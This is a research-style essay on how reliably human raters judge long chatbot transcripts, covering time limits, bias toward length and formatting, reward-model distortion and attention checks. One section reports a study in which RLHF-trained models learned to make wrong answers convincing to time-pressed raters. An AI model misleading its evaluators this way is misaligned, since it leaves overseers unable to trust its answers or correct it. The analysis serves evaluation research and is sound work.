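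QuALITY contains no conversations. The researchers tried adding transcripts of telephone calls, but dropped them after writers struggled to think of difficult questions. The calls were fairly short and mostly about simple everyday topics. A long chatbot transcript about tax or software would give writers much more material for difficult questions, but we can't infer an error rate for such transcripts from a test based on stories and articles.

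### When a time limit does no harm

Researchers test search engines by asking people whether a document is relevant to a particular search. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that limiting the time for these judgments could instead improve them, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the experiments in more detail. Workers in the United States and India judged news documents on a four-level scale from "not relevant" to "highly relevant". The researchers combined several workers' judgments of each document by majority vote and compared the result with grades six master's students had given in an earlier project.

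| Time per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Limiting workers to 15 or 30 seconds made almost no difference to these figures. This is easy to explain for the 30-second limit, because fewer than a quarter of US judgments took longer than that when there was no limit. But more than 40% of the unlimited US judgments took longer than 15 seconds, and workers who had to stop reading by then still did about as well as those with no limit.

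US workers did best when the document stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds and they couldn't answer sooner. Without a limit, a quarter of US judgments took less than seven seconds, so the fixed display may have helped mainly by preventing hasty answers. It also cut off the slowest workers, whose judgments tended to be worse, perhaps because they were multitasking.

The advantage of exactly 30 seconds may also be partly luck. US workers' kappa was 0.54 at both 25 and 37.5 seconds, although the number of workers per document differed too. The untimed experiment used only 40 documents, so few that chance alone can easily move a kappa by 0.1. The results are better evidence that a limit of 15 to 30 seconds did little harm than that it improved judgments.

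Hurrying probably did little harm mainly because the start of a document is enough to judge its relevance. In another experiment, workers saw some documents for only three seconds, long enough to read about a dozen words, and the US workers' kappa was still 0.39. A headline and an opening sentence often reveal what a news article is about, so a person who wants articles about black bear attacks can immediately reject one about interest rates. This fits the process described in *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement*, in which people form a preliminary judgment before they read on.

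Untimed readers thought that only about 22% of QuALITY's questions could be answered from a sentence or two of the passage, though they often disagreed about how much text a question needed.

Even for relevance judgments, quick reading worked less well on some topics. Maddalena found the lowest quality on two technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning, which had strict definitions of relevance. Checking a reply against detailed instructions from earlier in a conversation is more like judging these topics than the others. A time limit should do less harm when one reply is plainly off topic.

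### Hurried readers accept too much

The kinds of mistakes people make can change without the change showing in their overall accuracy. In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) had 48 people, nearly all students, judge newspaper articles under time limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Official assessors had judged half of the articles relevant. The table gives the results for full-length articles. The last two columns include a small statistical adjustment.

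| Limit | Average time taken | Correct judgments | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 69% | 64% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 14.1 seconds | 70% | 63% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 72% | 62% | 22% |

Across the whole study, which also included shortened articles, the limit had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but it clearly led people to accept more irrelevant articles. The skimmers in Duggan and Payne's first experiment made a similar mistake, accepting more false statements about minor details.

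Accuracy changed little partly because half of the articles were relevant, and accepting articles too readily causes no errors on the relevant ones. If only one article in ten had been relevant, the same habits would have produced about 69% correct judgments at 15 seconds and 76% at 60 seconds. Similarly, a rater who tends to accept a reply's claims will look fairly accurate when most replies are good and much less accurate when many contain mistakes.

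These students had at most a minute per article and often used much less, so the study can't show what would happen with enough time for careful reading. Both groups of relevance experiments also measured agreement with other people's opinions, a weaker standard than correctness on QuALITY's questions, most of which had one clearly correct answer.

### When the text argues for the wrong answer

The stories and news articles in these studies were not written to win raters' approval, but a chatbot trained on raters' judgments can get as much reward for a mistake that raters tend to miss as for a correct answer.

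Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used QuALITY's passages but kept only two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A language model chose an option and wrote a short argument for it. Then 35 raters, all native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, decided which option was correct. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes, enough to read about 18% of an average passage.

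The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ran the training twice, with different reward models. One was trained on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The other was trained on people's ratings of answers to this type of question.

| Reward model learned from | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
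|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |

Raters approved of the model's answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. Raters also made more mistakes, mainly because the model had become better at making wrong answers convincing. In the second training run, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

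Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the raters earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one and used the full three minutes both before and after the training. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller test with ten computing students, who had ten minutes to check each program. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the training.

The imperfect reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its accuracy improved and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. So a developer can't treat rater error as a fixed percentage, because training on approval can push a chatbot toward the kinds of answers that raters are worst at checking.

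The study had no untimed group, so it can't show how much more reading time would have helped. Raters were already wrong over 40% of the time before the training, compared with the 35% estimated above for people who had only 40 seconds. The comparison is loose, though, because Wen's raters always faced the most tempting wrong option, often with an argument in its favour. The models were also small and from 2023 and 2024, so we shouldn't expect current chatbots to produce changes of the same size.

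### What random mistakes do to a reward model

Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer reply A to reply B. Now suppose that each judgment has a probability e of being recorded the wrong way round. The share of judgments favouring A becomes

(1 − e) × 0.8 + e × 0.2 = e + (1 − 2e) × 0.8

The share is 77% when e is 5%, and 65% when e is 25%. An error rate of 25% is less extreme than it may sound, because it would result if half of the judgments were coin flips and the rest were correct.

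The reward model learns from the observed share. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the score gap that best fits a share p:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The last column below shows roughly how many judgments a developer would need to be fairly sure that A's lead over an even split isn't luck. It uses the common rule that the lead should be at least twice its standard error.

| Flipped judgments | Share favouring A | Learned score gap | Judgments needed |
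|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 7 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.21 | 10 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 40 |
| 35% | 59% | 0.36 | 120 |

When the share of flipped judgments rises from 5% to 25%, the score gap halves and the developer needs about 4.2 times as many judgments, or about 3.2 times as many for pairs that careful raters find nearly even. At 35%, the estimate for QuALITY's timed readers on a two-way choice, the developer needs about 12 times as many judgments as at 5%.

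Random flips increase the number of judgments needed, but they don't change the order of the replies as long as fewer than half of the judgments flip. A reply that 80% of careful raters prefer still ranks above one that 60% prefer. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the original share. For example, an observed 65% with a flip rate of 25% gives (0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.5), or 80%. This correction removes the distortion on average, but it doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed.

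The problem is more serious if the flip rate depends on length. If raters flip 5% of judgments on short conversations and 25% on long ones, the same real difference in quality would produce a score gap of 1.21 in a short conversation and 0.62 in a long one. A chatbot trained on these scores would gain about twice as much reward for an improvement in short conversations as for an equally valuable improvement in long ones. It could neglect long conversations even though most raters picked the better reply in both.

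### Mistakes that more judgments make worse

Errors that raters share don't average out, and they can even reverse the result. If raters have time to read only 32% of the 60-turn dessert conversation, about 68% of them miss the nut allergy. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of the raters who see the message choose the nut-free recipe, but only 10% of those who miss it do, because the almond cake looks nicer. The nut-free recipe then gets

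0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.37

or 37% of the votes. The learned score gap is about −0.52, so the reward model scores the dangerous reply higher.

If the raters who missed the allergy had guessed at random, the nut-free recipe would still have won, with 64% of the votes. It lost because those raters shared a preference for the almond cake.

Hiring more raters with the same habits makes the developer's label more stable but also more likely to be wrong. The majority picks the almond cake, the wrong reply, about 79% of the time with nine raters and more than 99% of the time with 101.

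The experiments give some reason to expect hurried raters to make consistent errors. The students in Rahbariasl's study accepted more irrelevant articles when they had less time, and the raters in Wen and colleagues' second training run were wrong more often than guessing would explain. Pang and colleagues don't report whether timed readers chose the same wrong options or spread their errors across all three. A developer could check for consistent errors in preference data by having a few people read a sample of long transcripts in full, with no time limit, and comparing their choices with the ordinary raters' majority. The errors are mostly random if that majority moves closer to the careful readers' choices as more raters join, but not if it settles on different choices.

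## Do longer transcripts make raters rely more on tone, formatting and length?

A rater who hasn't read everything still has to choose, and can easily do so using surface cues that don't require close reading, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. There is plenty of evidence that such cues sway people, but hardly anyone has tested whether they sway people more as transcripts get longer.

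A developer can measure raters' bias toward long, neatly formatted replies on short chats and apply the same correction everywhere if the bias is constant, but that correction will be too small for long transcripts if the bias grows with transcript length.

### What relying more on cues would look like

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula separates the possibilities. Let Q be how much better reply A is than reply B, S how much stronger its surface cues are, and L the length of the transcript:

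P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q(L) × Q + s(L) × S))

Raters put weight q(L) on quality and weight s(L) on cues such as tone, formatting and length. Both weights may change with the transcript's length, L. Raters rely more on cues when s(L) rises relative to q(L).

Suppose the weights are 1.0 and 0.3 on short transcripts. The table shows what could happen on long transcripts when A is one unit better but B's cues are two units stronger.

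| Situation | Weight on quality | Weight on cues | Raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 1.0 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Long, both weights halve | 0.5 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Long, only the quality weight halves | 0.5 | 0.3 | 48% |
| Long, the cue weight also rises | 0.5 | 0.4 | 43% |

If both weights halve, the judgments get noisier, but the majority of a large enough group of raters will still pick A. In the bottom two rows, the majority picks B, so adding raters makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

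Suppose raters give half as much weight to quality in longer transcripts, but the same weight to tone, formatting and length. A study that measured only the effect of formatting would find no change, even though raters had started to choose the worse reply. A proper test therefore has to measure the effect of quality as well as the effect of these cues.

### Why length might matter

The usual theory comes from research on persuasion. In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read arguments for a new exam requirement. Students who didn't expect the requirement to affect them found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who did expect it to affect them responded to the quality of the arguments.

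Attempts to replicate this line of research have had mixed results. In 2016 a project involving many laboratories failed to reproduce a related finding, that people who enjoy thinking respond more strongly to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu reproduced it a year later with a revised procedure. Neither study tested whether uninvolved readers judge by the number of arguments, which is the question most relevant to raters.

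If the theory holds, raters should rely more on tone, formatting and length when a transcript is long, because the content is harder to weigh and they are less willing to make the effort. But a longer conversation also gives raters more evidence about each chatbot, as in the *Spot The Bot* experiment, and neat formatting may stop impressing them after a few turns. The theory therefore makes a clear prediction only for raters who can't or won't keep up with the reading.

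### Confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how the tone of chatbot replies affected the number of mistakes raters noticed. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or instructions that didn't mention style. Raters from Prolific, an online research panel, marked whether each reply contained a factual error, and the researchers checked some of the replies themselves.

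| Instruction to the model | Replies with errors, according to raters | Replies with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. Raters reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive replies, compared with more than half for cautious ones. The researchers checked only 300 replies, roughly 60 for each instruction, so the exact rates are uncertain.

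The instructions asked raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But raters earned £0.60 per pair of replies and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both replies for seven kinds of error. Some raters probably relied on how a reply sounded because they had little time to look facts up.

Raters' general impression of a reply also seems to have affected their specific judgments. When the researchers showed them a reply to a different prompt, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also rated it as less factual, although there was no reason for its facts to be worse.

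The experiment used single replies, so it shows that tone can make raters miss errors but not that it makes them miss more in long conversations. A 60-turn transcript has many more claims to check, so a rater with the same few minutes could check a smaller share of them.

### Length and formatting in public votes

The evidence on length and formatting comes mostly from websites where volunteers ask a question, see two anonymous replies and vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the researchers behind Chatbot Arena added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For each feature, they calculate

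(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and put the result on a standard scale. Length is in tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) repeated the analysis with emoji and tone added. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on two rounds of votes about ten chatbots that AI agents had trained. The table compares the weights.

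| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A weight of 0.249 means raters prefer a reply one standard deviation longer than the other about 56% of the time when the two are otherwise equal.

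Long replies tend to have more lists and bold text, so a regression can't easily separate the effects of these features, and the weight it assigns to each can be partly due to chance. In RSI Arena, which had only about 800 usable votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second, the weight on bold text fell from 0.223 to nearly zero. A similar drop between short and long transcripts wouldn't show that raters had stopped caring about formatting.

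Tone had little weight in LMArena's 2025 analysis after it accounted for the model, length and formatting. The weight for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the weight on length. Before these adjustments, very cheerful replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but much of that advantage probably came from other differences between the cheerful models and the rest.

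Lack of time doesn't fully explain the preference for longer answers. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and the longer answer still won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. However, some voters may not have read both answers even though they had time to.

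The voting in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) is closer to the usual rating task, because people voted during their own conversations and both replies followed the same history. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other reply and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

People also tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. This looks like a pure surface cue, since a delay adds nothing to the text. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that the slower replies may have been better in some way the analysis missed. The report doesn't compare votes from early and late in a conversation, so we can't tell from it whether any of these preferences grow as a conversation gets longer.

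### What a reward model does with a preference for length

A reward model can turn raters' slight preference into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small chatbots on three preference datasets with short replies, averaging 45 to 236 tokens. Only one dataset, WebGPT, used judgments from people recruited to compare answers. Training on it increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

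The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after the training. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained, compared with 27% and 53% in the other two datasets.

In another experiment, the chatbot was trained without a reward model and rewarded only for getting close to a target length. AI judges preferred the result to the original chatbot 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training with the reward model. The judges may have had their own preference for length, so this doesn't show that people would have been equally satisfied.

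The WebGPT raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little from the raters' judgments except to prefer longer answers.

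Since then, leaderboards have started to adjust for style. Chatbot Arena has shown its adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The adjustment doesn't change what a developer's reward model learns from the original votes.

More recent evidence from the second round of RSI Arena suggests that training on votes can still lengthen answers, but doesn't always. Each AI agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. Five of the ten chatbots then wrote longer answers. The one with the shortest answers went from a median of 61 tokens to 508, while the top-rated one fell from 519 to 305 and remained top-rated.

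### Sometimes the longer reply is better

The chatbot whose answers grew from 61 tokens to 508 probably improved. Based on ratings adjusted for length and formatting, it would have won about 23% of votes against a reference chatbot before the change and 45% after it. People who ask for advice and get two sentences have good reason to prefer a fuller answer.

LMSYS makes the same point about its own analysis. Working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and a regression on votes can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy.

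Raters' preference for length and formatting may not be purely bias, because removing the influence of these features from a ranking did not bring it closer to independent tests of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of benchmark results. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language.

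So the adjustment didn't help, though the small change from formatting could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks also leave out much of what people want from a conversation. For example, a clear layout can make a reply more useful without making the model better at mathematics.

Experiments that change only the length give cleaner evidence. At NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to evaluate either an original peer review or a version padded with text that added almost no useful information. The padded reviews got higher scores, so at least some of the preference for length is a mistake, even among people who know the subject. However, peer reviews are much shorter than long transcripts, and the experiment didn't test whether padding raises scores more when there is more to read.

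Formatting also complicates any test of long transcripts, because careful raters might rightly give it more weight as replies get longer. Headings help a reader find things in a 2,000-word reply but do little for a 100-word one.

### The same words, read and heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared people's ratings of the same chatbot replies in text and audio. Half of the 94 participants, all in the United States, read the replies, and the other half heard them in a computer-generated voice. Participants rated pairs of replies on a scale from 1 to 100. There were 100 pairs in all, and about nine people rated each reply in each format. Readers could skim, but listeners had to play each reply to the end before they could replay it.

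Readers gave a reply 4.9 extra points for each standard deviation of additional length, while listeners gave 3.5. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length influences listeners less than readers because listeners can't skim or see at a glance how long a reply is. If this explanation is right, displaying replies as text encourages raters to use length as a cue, and a long transcript that invites skimming would encourage them more.

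But listeners may dislike long replies because they take longer to hear. When one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred a reply with three facts, while listeners preferred a reply with one. One listener complained that the three-fact reply had gone off course. This difference reflects what people want from speech, not more careful judgment by listeners.

Readers and listeners favoured the same reply in only 53 of the 100 pairs, but most of this disagreement could be noise rather than an effect of the format. In a follow-up analysis of 30 pairs, two random halves of the readers agreed on the winner just 54% of the time.

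Readers and listeners preferred different responses most often when the user's message made sense only in light of the previous turn. This happened in 68% of those pairs, compared with 35% of pairs with self-contained messages. Presentation may have a larger effect on judgments that depend on the conversation history, or the responses in those pairs may have been closer in quality.

### The pull of the ending

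Readers and listeners both rated the second reply slightly higher, by about 2.6 points. In their introduction, Broukhim and colleagues describe this recency effect as a feature of audio, but they found no difference between text and audio. The effect more likely arose because both groups saw or heard the replies one at a time.

Order seems to have little effect on votes when raters see replies side by side. In the Compar:IA data, the reply labelled A won 49.9% of about 137,000 votes. But raters can't take in two long transcripts at once and will usually read one and then the other, so order could matter more. Developers can cancel any such effect on average by showing each order to half of the raters.

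They can't do the same with the turns inside a conversation, because those have to stay in order. There is only weak evidence that the last turns have extra influence. Overall scores in the translation competitions followed the last sentences slightly more closely than the first, but people who skim tend to spend more time near the start.

Forgetting alone could make the ending more important as a conversation grows. Suppose a rater reads every turn, but each impression fades by 10% with every turn that follows. In a 10-turn conversation, the last five turns count 1.7 times as much as the first five. In a 30-turn conversation, the last five count 14 times as much, making up 43% of the rater's overall impression, while the first five make up only 3%.

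Although the rater remembers the shorter and longer conversations equally well, a warm closing summary would raise the chatbot's rating much more in the longer one, and a mistake in the fourth turn would lower it much less. Researchers could test this by moving the same good or bad exchange from the start of a conversation to the end, provided it makes sense in both places.

### The closest test so far

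Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes cast after one user message with votes cast after two or more, which made up about 11% of the total. The next table gives their results, converted to the kind of weights used above. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch.

| Feature | Weight, one user message | Weight, two or more | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.15 | 0.03 | 79% |
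| Headings | 0.08 | 0.03 | 58% |
| Length | 0.10 | 0.07 | 28% |
| Vocabulary variety | 0.15 | 0.13 | 14% |

In longer conversations, bold text lost most of its influence on votes, while the declines for length and vocabulary variety were small enough to be due to chance. If votes had only become more random, all four weights should have shrunk by about the same proportion. Voters notice vocabulary only by reading, so the results fit the idea that people who continue a conversation pay more attention to content and less to appearance.

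If longer conversations pushed people towards surface cues, we would expect the opposite. But the way Zilinskas and colleagues measured these cues could explain part of the result. They added up bold text, headings and length over all the replies visible at the time of the vote. Ten extra bold phrases stand out in one reply, but spread over five replies they amount to only two in each. The weight per phrase could therefore fall even if voters liked bold text as much as before. Vocabulary variety doesn't add up across replies in this way, and its weight barely changed.

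The voters also chose whether to continue the conversation. People who ask a follow-up question may be more interested in the answer, or have a different kind of problem, than people who vote straight away. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers let the effect of formatting vary by topic, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

Most of these conversations were short, with a median of 691 tokens of chatbot text, or perhaps 500 words. The voters had also written the questions themselves and read the replies as they arrived. Their task was very different from rating someone else's 10,000-word transcript.

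The study did not separately measure how good each reply was. The weight voters gave to quality could have fallen too, and without a measure of quality we can't calculate whether they relied on cues relatively more or less.

### How to test it properly

No study seems to have estimated both weights at different transcript lengths. Researchers could get much of the way there with votes that Compar:IA has already released:

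1. Sort the votes by the total number of words on the screen, with several bands instead of a single split between one message and more.
2. Measure cues as proportional differences, as Chatbot Arena does, so that they don't grow automatically with the number of turns.
3. Combine length, formatting and tone into one cue score, so that the results don't depend on how the regression divides the credit.
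4. Enter the last reply separately from the earlier ones, to measure the pull of the ending.
5. Have careful readers judge the quality of a sample from each band, with the formatting removed and no time limit.
6. Estimate the weights on quality and cues in each band, and compare their ratio.

Carefully reading a thousand pairs of 5,000-word conversations would take one person about 700 hours at a normal speed.

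Researchers also need enough votes on long conversations to detect a change in the weights. For evenly matched replies, the standard error of a weight is roughly 2 / √n, where n is the number of votes. With 1,000 votes in each of two bands, the standard error is about 0.06 for each weight and 0.09 for the difference between them. Researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.25, which is as large as Chatbot Arena's entire weight on length. The first round of RSI Arena had far too few votes for this, with only 86 accepted votes from conversations with follow-up questions.

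Scale AI's votes would suit the test better in some ways, because both replies follow the same history and one person can vote at several points in a conversation. But the company says it won't share the votes.

In public votes, people choose how long to talk. Researchers could solve this problem by adding unrelated turns to a conversation, as suggested earlier, and they could swap the formatting of the two responses at the same time. For the user with a nut allergy, half of the raters would see the safe recipe neatly formatted and the almond cake in plain text, and the other half would see the reverse.

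With the weights from the start of this section, and a difference of one unit in both quality and cues, 79% of raters would choose the safe recipe from a short transcript when it had the better formatting and 67% when it didn't, a gap of 12 percentage points. If a long transcript only made raters noisier, halving both weights, the gap would narrow to 7 points. If it made them rely more on cues, with weights of 0.5 for quality and 0.4 for cues, the gap would widen to 19 points.

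## Can attention checks tell whether a rater read the whole transcript?

Developers who worry about skimming usually rely on attention checks, which are questions or planted items meant to reveal raters who aren't reading. Most can catch someone who reads almost nothing, but it is much harder to tell a rater who read 60% of a long transcript from one who read all of it.

| Check | Whom it catches | How a partial reader can pass |
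|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in the text | People who skip that passage | Read that passage and skip others |
| Planted item with an obvious answer | People who answer at random | Glance at the item |
| Question about the content | People who missed that detail | Guess, or search for the answer |
| Minimum time | People who answer at once | Wait |
| Required summary or reason | People with nothing to write | Describe the last few turns |
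| Mouse or gaze record | People who barely looked at the text | Scroll through without taking it in |
| Repeated item | People who pick at random | Use the same shortcut twice |

### Instructions and planted items

Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko introduced a well-known instructional check in 2009. Participants saw a question about sports, but the text above it told them to ignore the question and click on the title. Removing the people who failed made the data less noisy.

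The German survey that asked people to click on a logo used the same kind of check. Its pass rate fell from 79% to 41% as the passage grew from 58 words to 347, so failing is weaker evidence about a person when the text is long. A developer who wanted nine raters who passed would also need to start with more people, about 22 at the longest length compared with 11 at the shortest. An instruction in the middle of a chatbot conversation would also look out of place, so a rater might spot it while scrolling.

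An attention check can be a whole planted conversation instead of a hidden sentence. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people read customer-service conversations and judged whether the customer was a person or a bot. The researchers planted one conversation with an obviously artificial customer and excluded anyone who didn't mark that customer as a bot, as well as anyone who didn't finish the study. These two rules removed four of the 20 people, but the paper doesn't report how many failed the attention check.

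Raters could answer "human", "bot" or "not sure", so someone picking at random would pass a third of the time, and someone who always answered "bot" would never fail. An obvious bot may also be recognizable from its first message. Live chats on similar tasks averaged about 14 turns in a separate experiment in the same study, and a rater could pass this check after reading a small part of a conversation that long.

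Passing an easy attention check can reveal little about whether a rater read the whole transcript. In the QuALITY reading test, hurried readers correctly answered most of the easy questions planted as checks, but fewer than half of the real ones.

### Questions about the content

In 2008, Aniket Kittur, Ed Chi and Bongwon Suh asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. In a second version, workers first had to count each article's references, images and sections, and list keywords that summarized the article.

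| Measure | Without the extra questions | With the extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless written comments | 49% | 3% |
| Median time | 1.5 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Correlation with experts' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The drop in useless comments is far too large to be luck, but the rise in the correlation could be chance because there were only 14 articles. Workers could count an article's pictures without reading it, so the questions may have worked mainly by showing them that someone could check their answers. The extra time doesn't prove careful reading either. Four minutes is enough to read about 980 words, and workers spent part of that time counting and writing.

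Asking raters to count the turns in a chatbot transcript would be a similarly weak check. It would be better to ask about a detail that a good reply depends on, such as which food the user said they were allergic to. But raters who see that question before they read will look for the answer and learn about the allergy, which changes the judgment the developer wanted to test. The developer can avoid this by asking afterwards, with the transcript hidden, though the question then tests memory as well as reading.

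### Times and reading records

In the IFLLM study, Chang and colleagues set a minimum of 90 seconds per topic, which is enough time to read about 357 words. Workers who compared two replies to each of their three or more questions had at least six replies to read. If they spent all 90 seconds reading and none typing, they could read about 60 words per reply.

A developer could set the minimum viewing time by transcript length, at 25 seconds per 100 words, so a 6,000-word transcript would stay open for at least 25 minutes. Raters would then gain nothing by finishing early, but they could do something else until the time was up, and honest fast readers would have to wait.

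Chang and colleagues also recorded where workers looked. They set minimums for how much of the gaze data fell inside the reply boxes and for the share of characters a worker viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum, although the researchers had recruited only people with strong records on Mechanical Turk. The researchers then read workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 workers whose summaries were weak or noncommittal. Those 24 were 29% of all workers but had done only 9.4% of the tasks.

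The manual review was sensible, because a poor webcam can produce a poor gaze record. How people read is also related to what they prefer. When Chang and colleagues added mouse and gaze data to a model that predicted which reply a worker preferred, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 64%. If raters abandon a plainly bad reply after two sentences, a strict minimum for the share of text viewed will discard some of the easiest and most reliable judgments.

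### Written reasons

Raters who must write a reason at least need something to say about the replies. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had people compare two possible actions by an AI agent and explain every choice. Another AI model scored how specific each explanation was and flagged the weak ones. The researchers manually reviewed raters with many flags and, when they confirmed that the work was poor, removed everything those raters had submitted. They also removed clearly rushed judgments, leaving a final dataset of 3,516 judgments from 599 raters.

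An audit like this should catch reasons such as "A is better", but it is less useful for finding out whether a rater read the history. The raters in this study could write reasons good enough to pass after seeing a short story, the user's instruction and the two final actions, but not the agent's long record of tool use. When they judged whether an action left out something relevant, they relied largely on what the other action included.

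A rater who skips the history of a chatbot conversation can still write a detailed comparison of two dessert recipes without knowing that the user mentioned a nut allergy earlier. Developers could ask raters to name the earlier message that mattered most to their choice. That answer would be harder to make up, though sometimes no earlier message matters.

### Repeated items

Developers can also show raters the same item twice and see whether they give the same answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. It estimates that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to measure that person's consistency.

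Repeating short items is cheap, adding $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. But comparing two replies after a 10,000-word history takes about 45 minutes, so 15 repeats would take each rater more than 11 hours. A rater who spent 45 minutes on a comparison might also remember the earlier choice and repeat it.

Consistency is also weak evidence that a rater read the whole transcript. A rater who always picks the longer reply will give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated, without reading either reply.

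### How much one question reveals

Suppose a rater reads a share c of a transcript, and the developer asks about a randomly chosen detail. The question has m options, and the rater guesses if they didn't read the relevant part. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / m

A rater who reads 60% of the transcript passes a four-option question 70% of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). The chance of passing three independent questions is 34% (0.70³).

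| Share of transcript read | Passes one question | Passes all three | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 93% | 79% | 46% |

One attention-check question barely separates raters who read the whole transcript from raters who read 60% of it. If a group were split evenly between the two, full readers would make up 59% of those who passed one question and 74% of those who passed three.

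These figures depend on the questions being spread across the transcript. If all three ask about the same few turns, a rater who read those turns passes all three, and the chance of a perfect score for someone who read 60% of the transcript rises from 34% to about 61%. Raters can also guess correctly more than one time in four. One AI model got 43% of QuALITY's questions right from the questions and options alone, and a rater who guessed that well would pass a single question 77% of the time after reading 60% of the text.

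Asking more questions and requiring a perfect score would reject many raters who read the whole transcript, because careful readers make mistakes too. QuALITY's untimed readers answered 91.2% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, a rater who read everything would miss at least one of three questions 24% of the time, and at least one of ten 60% of the time.

Allowing a few mistakes works better. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a rater who reads the whole transcript and answers 91.2% of questions correctly passes 95% of the time. A rater who reads 60% of the transcript, and is equally accurate on the parts they read, passes 26% of the time. But few developers will want to write ten good questions for every transcript. They could spread the questions over several transcripts, which would show how thoroughly a rater usually reads but not whether they read a particular one.

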